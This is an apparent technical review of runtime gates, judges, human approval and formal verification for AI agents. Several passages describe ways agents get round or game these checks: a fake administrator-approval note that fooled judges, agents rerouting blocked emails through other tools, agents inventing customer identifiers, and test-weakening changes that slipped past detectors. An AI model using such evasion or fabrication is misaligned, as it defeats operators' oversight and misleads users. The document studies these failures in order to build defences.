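A fact can change after the gate checks it but before the action takes effect. Suppose the plumber has received $430 today and two runs of the assistant each propose another $70 at the same time. If both checks read the total before either payment changes it, both pass, and the plumber receives $570. To enforce the $500 cap, the payment system has to check and update the total in one indivisible step.

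*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the timing of a check matters. It defined 16 database operations, such as granting a role or deleting a file, and had a second program change the data just before the operation took effect. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless.

| How the guard checks | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that led to a block |
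|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check authorisation in another system, and the other conditions during the write | 9.1% | 0% |
| Block if the record has changed since the agent read it | 0% | 80% |
| Check all the stated conditions during the write | 0% | 0% |

With the worst possible timing, checking first was no better than not checking. The 9.1% comes from permissions that someone revoked after the authorisation check but before the write. The trials covered eleven conditions equally, and 9.1% is one in eleven, so apparently every such revocation failed to stop the write. When the other program made its changes at random moments instead, separate checks let through unsafe writes in at most 0.5% of attempts. That may be tolerable in practice, but it rules out claiming that separate checks prevent every unsafe write.

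Even the best guard protects only against the conditions its designers wrote down. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards outside those conditions, and the guard stopped none of them. In one, the agent deleted a file just after another job had started to rely on it. That dependency was recorded in a different table, which the guard did not check. Adding a check of that table was not enough, because the other job could still add its entry during the deletion. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to lock the file's record first.

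The gate should also get its facts from its own records, not from the agent. In one variant, the gate blocked a write if the record's version number differed from the one the model supplied. Some small models often copied the number wrongly, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes because the wrong number happened to match the changed record's version. When the software stored the version number itself, no unsafe writes occurred.

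Human approvals can go stale in the same way. *HGC* (2026) mentions a Microsoft proposal that would tie each approval to one action, check it again at execution and allow the agent to use it only once.

### When the rule needs a judgement

A gate that enforces the assistant's data rule needs a judge, typically a language model, to score how likely each email is to contain personal data, because a lookup cannot determine this. The gate blocks an email to an unapproved recipient if the score reaches a threshold. As with a monitor, lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless emails.

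Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to show that this trade-off has a limit. For any given miss rate, no model or combination of models can push the rate of false blocks below a certain minimum using the same information. More information can lower that minimum. For example, a judge with a list of Shane Mac's accounts could have told that the bank balance his agent posted in Slack was his own.

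An operator can use conformal calibration to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on the miss rate. The operator collects n emails that break the rule, has the judge score them and sorts the scores. If the next violation in use resembles these, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among them. So if the gate blocks every email that scores at or above the k-th lowest score, it misses the next violation with probability at most k / (n + 1). With 199 known violations and a target miss rate of 5%, k is 10.

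With only 18 known violations, even k = 1 gives 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above the 5% target. The gate can then meet the target only by blocking every email, which makes the guarantee valid but trivial.

Ray's experiment tested 23 judges on 97 compliant instructions and 35 violations from AgentDojo, using half of the examples at a time for calibration. With a 5% target, the method set the gate to block everything, whichever judge it used. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant instructions. The judges scored instructions without the surrounding conversation, so a judge with more context might do better.

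A run with several emails needs a stricter target for each email. If the assistant may send 20 emails in a run and the operator wants at most a 5% chance that any of them leaks data, the simplest method is to divide by 20 and aim for 0.25% per email. Calibrating the check to that target requires at least 399 known violations. The bound holds even if every email is a violation, so the operator doesn't need to know the base rate. Ray also gives a version that avoids the division by calibrating on whole runs, but those runs have to resemble the ones in use.

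The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more than 5% of violations, so the guarantee is weaker than a risk bound that holds with 95% confidence for the specific deployment. The guarantee also fails if violations in use differ from the known ones, and the effect can be large. Claude Code's classifier missed between 5.7% and 81% of violations, depending on who had chosen them.

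An attacker can create such a difference on purpose. Ray edited the text that the judges read, adding a short note that claimed an administrator's approval. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges in that test. If an operator could prove that no attack raises the miss rate by more than some small amount, they could calibrate to a stricter target and restore the guarantee. Testing attacks can't prove this, because an untested one may work better.

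### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Suppose two assistants behave identically without a gate, and both sometimes email a bank balance to a stranger. When a gate blocks the email, one assistant gives up, while the other rewords it and tries again, which gives the judge another chance to miss the violation. Records of ungated runs don't show this difference. Ray proves that no method using only ungated runs and the judge's scores on them can always determine how much a gate would have to block to keep the agent safe.

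Ray also reran a small agent, with 7 billion parameters, on 949 attacked tasks with and without a gate.

| Gate's judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger judge's improvement was too small to rule out chance. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge's gate, and 22 succeeded only with it. Variation between runs may explain some of those 22, but an operator who applied the judge to old records would have seen none of them. To learn how a gated agent behaves, the operator has to run it with the gate on and let it continue after refusals.

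An exact guarantee also ensures little about the rest of the task. The cap holds however the assistant reacts to a refusal, but the plumber may still not get paid. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring, which includes gates, to be the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. They found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps.

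### How existing gates differ

An operator can choose among several designs, which differ in the rules they can express and in what they take for granted.

| System | What its rules can refer to | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The proposed action and the sequence of earlier events | A program can check every condition in the rules. |
| Progent | Which tools the agent may call, and with what arguments | The permissions match what the task needs. |
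| CaMeL | Where data came from and where it may go | The user's request is trustworthy and is enough to plan the task. |
| FORGE | Everything an action may depend on, across several agents | FORGE intercepts every relevant event and labels the data correctly. |
| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | Each tool call or message between agents | No code in the agent's process bypasses the toolkit. |

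AgentSpec and Progent suit rules such as "email only people on the approved list". Ray classes both as gates that can enforce such rules exactly if the facts they rely on are correct. Palumbo and colleagues say that neither can trace a chain of dependencies between events, which the rule about the vendor's document requires. They designed FORGE, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

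CaMeL changes the design of the agent so that it plans its steps from the user's request before carrying any of them out. This keeps untrusted data from changing the plan. In the vendor example, the agent would plan to read the document, summarise it and email the summary to the user. The attacker's text could distort the summary, but it could not add a step that opens the internal file. The design fits less well when the user wants the agent to read a document and then decide what to do.

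Microsoft's toolkit, the example from industry, has a policy engine that checks the operator's rules before each tool call. Developers add it as a library, so it works with agents written in several programming languages. However, *AgentKernel* (2026), which presents a rival system, points out that the library runs in the same process as the agent, so any code in that process could in principle bypass it. This weakness matters little if the agent can only choose from a fixed list of tools. If the agent can write code and run it in that process, the operator can't support an exact claim with the policy engine alone.

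## What should happen when an action is refused?

The agent's actions after a refusal determine whether the plumber still gets paid and whether the payment follows the rules. The safe success rate is the share of all runs in which the agent completes the task without breaking a rule.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this rate in *The Verifier Tax* using τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. They ran 165 tasks three times each with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, under three designs. One design had no gate. In the strictest, the agent's own model also acted as the gate, with the company's policy rules in its prompt. When the gate refused an action, the agent received the reason and could revise it.

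| Model and tasks | Success, no gate | Safe success, no gate | Success, strictest gate | Safe success, strictest gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The gates stopped up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. Blocking unsafe actions therefore does not guarantee a safe result. However, these figures don't show that blocking lowered the safe success rate, because the rate was already at most 2.6% without a gate.

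The most common violation was an invented identifier. In one run without a gate, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's system accepted this, and the run scored as a success. The audit found invented or ungrounded data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. The strictest gate could do little about such searches because its prompt required it to approve every tool that looks up a customer's identity. The figure of 94% of actions stopped therefore presumably excludes most of these searches.

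Refusals alone had a modest effect on success. Among runs with a gate, 21.3% of those with no refusals or tool errors succeeded, compared with 18.7% of those with only refusals and 7.7% of those with both. The gated designs also used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

Dantas and colleagues interpret the result to mean that agents find other unsafe routes when a gate blocks them. That may happen, but it can't explain why safe success was just as rare without a gate. They rate the certainty of the finding as very low because it comes from one unreplicated study.

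### Replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report much better results on the same benchmark in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Their gate, Agent-C, checks each tool call against formal rules and makes the model replace any call that breaks them. Suppose a customer asks to return a camera and the agent tries to open the order before identifying the customer. Agent-C discards that call, and the model tries again until it produces a permitted call, such as looking up the customer's email address. If the model fails too many times, it receives an error message and no forbidden call runs.

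Every Agent-C run followed the rules by design, because Kamath and colleagues scored the runs against the same formal rules that Agent-C enforced. The share of tasks completed is more informative. They count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so the figures below are safe success rates under those rules. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call, and AgentSpec is a rule-based gate. Both refuse a forbidden call and return an error message.

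| Model and tasks | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 17.0% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% | not tested | not tested | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | not tested | not tested | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 71.0% | not tested | not tested | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | not tested | not tested | 42.8% |

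Agent-C helped the weaker model far more than the stronger ones. But AgentSpec also raised the safe success rate, and did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. So an accurate check may matter as much as a replacement action.

Several differences could explain why Sah and colleagues found so few safe successes. Their gate was a small language model, while Agent-C is a program that can query the shop's records. Their simulated customers also ran on a much weaker model. Model size is probably not the main reason, since Qwen3-8B, which is slightly smaller than GLM-4-9B, reached 42% on the shop tasks with Agent-C.

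The two studies also define violations differently. Agent-C's rule for opening an order requires a successful customer look-up that matches the order's owner, but it doesn't require the customer to have supplied the details. If the agent guessed them correctly, it would satisfy Agent-C's rule but fail the audit that Sah and colleagues used. Given how often GPT-OSS-20B invented identifiers, this difference could account for much of the gap. Scoring both designs with the same audit would show how much of the gap it explains.

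An operator can also tell the agent what it may do instead. The gate in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) returns the broken rule and a permitted next step. For example, if a travel policy requires an agent to check the distance before booking a train and the agent tries to book first, the gate refuses the booking and suggests the distance check. It also doesn't let the agent finish until it has done every required step, up to a limit on the number of calls. This partly solves the problem that a gate cannot make an agent act.

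Anand and colleagues counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five runs. With their gate, GPT-5.4 mini's score on airline tasks rose from 34% to 61%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's score on shop tasks rose only from 23% to 26%, within the margin of error. Agents that received refusals without such advice often repeated the blocked call.

Advice can't help an agent complete a task if the refusal was a mistake. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a guard correctly blocked an unauthorised action in 13 runs, and the agent still achieved the authorised result in 12 of them. The guard also blocked an authorised action in nine runs, and the agent failed to achieve the result in all nine. *TACT-Bench* (2026) found the same on a larger scale. One guard permanently refused authorised actions in 101 of 1,242 harmless runs, and 100 of those 101 runs failed.

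### The fallback in aviation

Aircraft engineers use an approach called runtime assurance to get safe behaviour from a controller they can't fully verify. It has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which normally flies the aircraft;
- a monitor, which checks whether the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits;
- a switch, which takes control away from the untrusted controller;
- a fallback, which is simple enough to verify and brings the aircraft back to safety.

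The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is the classic version. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a high-assurance controller that can override a high-performance but less verified one. The standard ASTM F3269 sets out a similar arrangement for aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way.

In the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, the human pilot has the role of the untrusted controller. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic pull-up and compares it with a map of the terrain. If a pull-up will soon be too late to clear the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It then returns control to the pilot.

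The safety argument for such a system depends on the monitor acting while the fallback can still work, and on the fallback being safe from wherever the aircraft is at that moment. It doesn't depend on the controller's skill. For example, even a pull-up that engineers have thoroughly verified won't work if it starts too late.

A gate for an AI agent already acts as both the monitor and the switch. The operator still has to choose a fallback, and refusing the action is enough only if the situation is safe without it.

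### Hold, roll back or hand over

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a software agent can usually just stop. Doing nothing breaks none of the assistant's three rules, but stopping halfway through a task can leave the user worse off. For example, if the assistant cancels one plumber and the gate then refuses the deposit for another, the user has no plumber. The operator could prevent this by having the gate check the deposit before the assistant cancels anything, though the facts might change between the two steps.

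Holding an action leaves time to approve or cancel it. For example, the assistant can save an email as a draft or schedule a transfer for later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a short window, such as 30 seconds, in which the user can cancel a medium-risk action. That helps only if the user is watching, because the action goes ahead if nobody responds. If an email may contain personal data, it is safer to leave the draft unsent until somebody approves it.

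Rollback works for changes that the operator controls, such as edits to a file with a saved earlier version. Qin and colleagues tested a system with monitoring and rollback on simulated robots. When conditions changed during a task, the system cut unsafe continuation from 100% to 22%, and 91% of recoveries succeeded. Rollback can't undo an email sent to a stranger. The assistant can send a correction or ask the recipient to delete the message, but the email has already broken the data rule. Getting transferred money back may depend on the bank or the recipient. The gate therefore has to stop these actions beforehand, while rollback can serve as a second defence for reversible actions.

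The agent can also hand the decision to a person. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that first returns corrective feedback and lets the agent retry. If the retries run out, the guard blocks the action permanently and sends a person the full history. The gates that Sah and colleagues tested instead let the last proposal through after three refusals in a row. This happened in only 28 runs, but it would rule out any exact claim about the gate.

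The fallback should also cover other routes to the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that coding agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a user denies permission. If an email is refused, the assistant might post the same text in Slack. If the operator wants the content held, the hold has to apply to every tool that could send it.

### Human approval has limited capacity

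A hand-over is safe only if someone can make the decision in time. Suppose 30 requests arrive each hour and one reviewer needs three minutes for each. The reviewer can handle 20 an hour, so the queue grows by ten an hour. After four hours, 40 requests are waiting and a new one will take two hours to reach the front. If the plumber needs a deposit within the hour, the request will expire before the reviewer sees it. The operator has to decide beforehand what happens to expired requests. Approving them automatically would let actions through without review whenever the reviewer is overloaded.

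Reviewers also approve actions they should question. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. People who had to approve or refuse each action spent about eight seconds on each request and allowed 40% of these overreaching actions.

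That average includes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of them approved and many users might welcome. They still approved 32% of the other requests. More than a third let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and just as many let it read private messages.

Asking less often did not make people more careful. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but 60% of the out-of-task actions went ahead, and people approved 67% of those they were asked about. Fatigue from too many requests can't easily explain that approval rate. The comparison is limited because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, and nobody's real money or data was at risk.

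Reports from use also point to fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do. Because the sample includes only reports of problems, it can't show how often approval fails.

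Showing reviewers fewer approval prompts should help if the right ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found this in a simulation of reviewer fatigue, where each prompt made the reviewer more likely to approve the next one. The best approval policy depended on how strong this effect was assumed to be, so an operator can't adopt a policy from the simulation without measuring fatigue in their own reviewers.

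*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes that the software learn from past behaviour and stop asking about actions the user always approves. That seems reasonable for web searches but riskier for payments. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. The software would then learn from a tired user's approvals to stop asking.

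An operator who relies on human approval should test the reviewers like any other component. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals that contain a material error, which the software blocks even if reviewers approve them. If reviewers approve nearly all the planted errors, the agent is effectively working without human review.

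### Mandatory checks or a weighted score?

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a set of rules for deciding when an agent may act. Each mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown, and the agent may act only if every applicable check passes. Otherwise it must retry, switch to another component, ask a person, defer or stop. Retries are limited, and an approval lapses if the action or the relevant facts change.

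One of the contract's checks is review capacity: a qualified reviewer must be available, with a queue short enough to meet the deadline. If not, the agent defers or stops, and a missed deadline never counts as approval. In Zabolotnii's medical example, an agent preparing a medication order finds that the patient's medication list is out of date. It has to refresh the list and then get a clinician's approval before placing the order.

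A common alternative is to combine risk signals into a weighted score and refuse the action if the score reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii took an example from a software vendor's documentation, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. If the signal with the largest weight indicates with 85% certainty that a message asks for login credentials, it contributes 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38. If the other two signals are at zero, the total stays below 0.6 and the message gets through, because low risk on those two offsets high risk on the first.

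He compared the two approaches on file changes proposed by a coding agent. He wrote 63 faulty changes that the gate should block, such as changes containing hidden passwords. Without seeing the gate or the earlier cases, OpenAI's Codex then wrote another 79 faulty changes, some that should be blocked and others that should go to human review.

| Decision rule | Admitted, of Zabolotnii's 63 | Admitted, of Codex's 79 |
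|---|---|---|
| Every mandatory check must pass | 0 | 35 |
| Weighted score, published threshold | 56 | 78 |
| Weighted score, tuned threshold | 0 | 35 |

The published score rule caught only seven of the 63 because a change had to trigger two signals to reach the threshold of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.05, the score rule made the same decision as the mandatory checks in every case. Zabolotnii proves that, for signals that are either on or off, the two rules agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one signal is then enough to refuse the action, just as any one failed check is. If the threshold is higher than a signal's weight, a change that triggers only that signal gets through. The proof assumes that both rules use the same detectors and that each signal sometimes occurs alone.

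So the tuned score is equivalent to a set of mandatory checks, and its exact weights no longer matter. The mandatory checks are still easier to maintain, because nobody can weaken them by accident when adjusting a weight. The proof doesn't cover signals that vary continuously, such as a language model's estimate of how likely an email is to contain personal data. Each of those signals needs a threshold before it can serve as a mandatory check.

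Both rules admitted the same 35 of Codex's 79 changes because the detectors had not flagged them. Eleven of the 35 contained placeholder passwords that the scanner ignores by design, six weakened tests in a way the detectors were never meant to catch, and two got through because of a flaw in the test setup. The other 16 were detector failures, or 26% of the 62 changes that the detectors should have caught. Seven of the 16 contained login credentials in forms the scanner did not recognise, such as fragments spread over several lines. Eight switched off tests in ways the test detector did not cover, and one used an unusual Unicode file path.

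Improving the decision rule or the fallback cannot fix this, because the rule uses only the detectors' results and the fallback starts only after a refusal.

The zero in the table for Zabolotnii's own cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because he measured the detectors on the same collection of cases he had used to improve them. Codex's cases gave a fairer estimate because their writer had not seen the detectors. After an operator fixes the 16 misses, though, measuring the improved detectors requires new cases from someone who hasn't seen the fixes.

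## What can be formally proved about an agent?

Formal verification can cover situations that a gate's test cases miss because nobody thought of them. It needs a mathematical model of the system, a property that the system should have, and a proof that the property holds in every case the model allows. A program called a proof checker can confirm each step of the proof.

The assistant's cap rule gives a small example. For each recipient, the model contains one number, T, which is the day's recorded total in dollars and starts at 0. When the assistant proposes a transfer of a dollars, the gate allows it only if T + a ≤ 500, and then adds a to T. The property to prove is that T never exceeds 500. It holds at the start. If it holds before a proposal, it holds afterwards, because the gate either leaves T unchanged or has just checked that the new total is at most 500. T therefore stays within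 the limit after any number of proposals, whatever the assistant proposes.

But the user cares about the money sent, and T is only a record of it. Suppose the plumber has received $500 and the assistant proposes a transfer of −$100. The gate allows it and T falls to 400, while the payment system ignores the negative amount. The gate will then allow another $100, bringing the plumber's total to $600. A tester might never try a negative payment, but a proof that the money sent never exceeds $500 must cover that case.

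The proof still depends on how well the model matches the real system. This model handles one proposal at a time, so it would not have exposed the two simultaneous payments that brought the plumber's total to $570.

A language model is much harder to reason about than a gate, because it has billions of parameters and no simple description of how it produces its output. Most proofs about agents therefore concern the software around the model.

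### The workflow graph

Many developers build an agent as a workflow graph. Each node is a step, such as a language model call, a tool call or a human approval, and the arrows show which steps may follow it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph from code written in four common frameworks and checks it without running the agent. In the paper's example, an email agent sorts messages into urgent and normal. The developer has added a drafting step for normal messages but forgotten to connect it to the sending step. The tool finds the dead end and prints the path that leads to it.

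The tool can also check whether a person must approve every payment. It deletes all the human steps from the graph and searches for a path from the start to the payment step. Any path it finds bypasses approval. If there is none, every path to a payment in the original graph passes through a human step. Structural checks like this one take about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

Xavier and colleagues ran the tool on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, such as a dead end or a loop with no exit, and ten failed a policy that required a human step. These figures don't show how common the problems are in real agents, because the researchers wrote the workflows and included typical mistakes. The policy was also weaker than the check just described, because it required only that a human step appear somewhere in the graph. A workflow with approval for refunds but none for payments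 would pass.

A proof about the graph applies to the agent only if the graph represents the agent accurately. For one framework, the tool recognises human steps by looking for "human" in their names. It would miss an approval step called `manager_review` and raise a false alarm. It would presumably also count a step called `humanise_reply` as human approval, which is a more dangerous mistake.

Even if the graph is correct, the proof covers only the order of the steps, not their content, so the reviewer may still approve a fraudulent payment. The method can also prove little when one language model repeatedly chooses among all its tools, as the assistant does. The graph then has a path from the model to every tool, and the main property left to prove is that each path passes through a gate.

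### Policy code written by a language model

An operator can also ask a language model to write the gate's rules as code, and then verify the code. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), the operator states a rule in English. A language model writes a short Python function that allows or denies an action, along with formal conditions on the function's inputs and result. A program verifier then tries to prove that the result meets its conditions for all permitted inputs. If the proof fails, the language model gets the error and revises its work.

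For the data rule, the condition might be that the function denies any email that contains personal data and goes to an unapproved address. The proof would cover every combination of inputs, but it would not show that the condition matches the operator's rule. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check this. The proof also would not show that the inputs are true. When the agent proposes an email, a language model classifies the text as containing personal data or not. If that classification is wrong, the function can make the wrong decision even though it satisfies the proved condition.

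On a benchmark that bars certain users from certain web activities, VeriGuard with GPT-4o failed to block 1% of the forbidden actions, and about 9% of the actions it blocked were ones the user was permitted to take. The verifier had checked the code, so most of these errors presumably came from the conditions or the inputs. On a benchmark about access to hospital databases, the same system made no errors.

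Miculicich and colleagues also tested VeriGuard against attacks on agents. These are the averages over four kinds of attack for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| A language model judges compliance directly | 0% | 40.2% |
| VeriGuard | 0% | 63.3% |

Stopping the attacks didn't require the proofs. A language model without any verified code also stopped them all, and when VeriGuard's components were added one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before formal verification was added. VeriGuard's advantage here was that the agent completed more tasks.

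### The policy engine

The program that applies the rules can also contain mistakes. Amazon Web Services developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing rules, called policies, about who may do what. It now uses Cedar to check agents' tool calls in AgentCore, its service for running agents. Cedar's engine allows a request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team modelled the engine in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and proved seven properties of the model. One is that the engine denies a request whenever a forbid policy applies. The proof is short because the model lists the forbid policies that apply and allows the request only if the list is empty. The team also proved that the engine denies requests by default, that the order of the policies makes no difference, and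 that the engine always finishes.

The hardest of these proofs was about the validator, which checks policies before use. The engine ignores any policy that causes an error. If a developer writes a policy to forbid large transfers but misspells "amount", the engine ignores the policy and may allow them. The team proved that a policy accepted by the validator never causes this type of error, as long as requests have the expected format.

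Other errors are still possible, so it matters how an operator writes the cap rule. Suppose a policy forbids a transfer when total + amount > 500, and the assistant proposes an amount so large that the sum exceeds the largest number Cedar can represent. The policy causes an error and does not apply, so a general permit policy could let the transfer through. The bank would surely reject such a payment, but the operator can avoid the problem by permitting transfers only when total + amount ≤ 500. If the same error occurs, no permit policy applies and the engine denies the request.

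The proofs cover the Lean model, but AWS's products run a separate program written in Rust, which has 15,693 lines to the model's 1,673. The team checks the Rust program by running both on millions of random inputs and comparing their answers. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 more. Ten of the 21 were found by comparing the Rust program with the model, and eight were in the parts that read and format policies, which have no model. The claim that the Rust program always obeys a forbid policy therefore rests partly on testing, though the testing is unusually thorough.

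Cedar also has no memory. It can compare the day's total with $500, but other software has to keep the total, and Cedar's proofs don't cover that software.

An operator can also prove properties of their own Cedar policies. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) verifies five analyses that answer questions about all possible requests, such as whether two sets of policies always give the same decision. Each analysis turns the question into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which either finds a counterexample or proves there is none. Torlak proved that the analyses never miss a counterexample or report a false one, as long as the solver works correctly. A demonstration tool built on them found redundant or overlapping policies in three of eight example applications published by Cedar's developers.

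AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an agent that may give a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. Someone then changes the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the change looks like a tightening. Cedar's analysis shows that the new policy is more permissive, but it can't establish whether the shop intended that, or that a cap of $5,000 should have been $500.

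### The model's answers to one prompt

For a fixed prompt, it is also possible to prove bounds on the probability that the language model itself gives an acceptable response. A model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to calculate the bounds. It explores the most likely responses first and applies a fixed test, called an oracle, to each complete one.

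Suppose the prompt asks the assistant to write to the plumber, and the oracle checks that the user's bank balance does not appear. With invented figures, the search might begin like this:

| Response examined | Found acceptable | Found unacceptable | Not yet explored | Probability of an acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0–100% |
| First (probability 60%), no balance | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60–100% |
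| Second (25%), no balance | 85% | 0% | 15% | 85–100% |
| Third (5%), states the balance | 85% | 5% | 10% | 85–95% |

The lower bound counts only the responses that have passed the oracle. The upper bound also counts all the unexplored responses, as if they would pass. The true probability must lie between the two bounds whenever the search stops, whereas an estimate from sampled responses could be wrong because the sample happened to be unrepresentative.

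Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. They call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below a chosen threshold. BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as a sampling method did with the same budget.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches directly for harmful responses, steering towards text that is likely to be harmful, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the steering works badly. The method can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful responses.

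BEAVER can in principle prove that a prompt is safe, but only by the oracle's definition of safe. If the oracle searches for digits and the model writes the balance in words, BEAVER counts the leak as acceptable. A more serious limit for agents is that the bounds hold only for a fixed prompt, and whatever an agent reads becomes part of its prompt. If an operator calculates bounds and the agent then reads a stranger's email, those bounds no longer apply. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the method to many prompts by sampling them, but the result is a statistical claim about one particular mix of prompts. With reasoning models, they sample the reasoning and bound only the answer that follows.

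### From English to a formal rule

Proofs need formal properties, but most operators start with rules in English, which must be translated first. *Planetarium* (Zuo et al., 2024) tested how well language models do a similar task, turning descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. It compared the meaning of each translation with a correct version. GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases but had the correct meaning in only 24.8%, so software that checks only the form would have accepted nearly all the wrong ones. Dantas and colleagues put the share of correct translations on this benchmark at between 24.8% and 34.2%.

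Those figures are a poor guide to what an operator should expect now. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and describing a planning puzzle is a different task from writing an access rule. VeriGuard later used the same model, with tests and a verifier to correct its work. The resulting policies made the right decision in 95% of cases on one benchmark and all cases on the other. Those benchmarks have fairly simple rules, and they measure decisions, which can be right even if the formal conditions are wrong. Still, the comparison suggests that feedback helps a lot. AWS also feeds errors from Cedar's validator and analysis back to the language model that drafts policies, and reports a significant improvement without giving a figure.

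People also write formal rules that don't mean what they intended. Xavier and colleagues present a rule called "Deploy approval", written as `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. By their definition, an agent breaks this rule only if it deploys software a second time without an approval since the first. An agent that deploys once and never gets approval complies. Their rule language has no operators that refer to past events, which may be why the rule puts approval after deployment. A valid proof that an agent obeys this rule would give very little protection.

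There is little evidence on how well any of these methods work. Dantas and colleagues graded the nine main claims in their survey using GRADE, a scale for the certainty of evidence. Seven received the lowest grade, "very low", because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. Further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures for measurements such as translation accuracy or attack rates, but the theorems don't need replication.

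### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from an agent's software to its effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a programme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may guarantee a limit on the probability of harm.

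The case for formal proof starts from the limits of testing. A capable AI system will meet situations its testers did not foresee, and it may behave differently in them. If a failure could be catastrophic, good behaviour in tests is weak grounds for deploying the system. A proof could also cover the unforeseen situations, provided the world model it relies on includes them.

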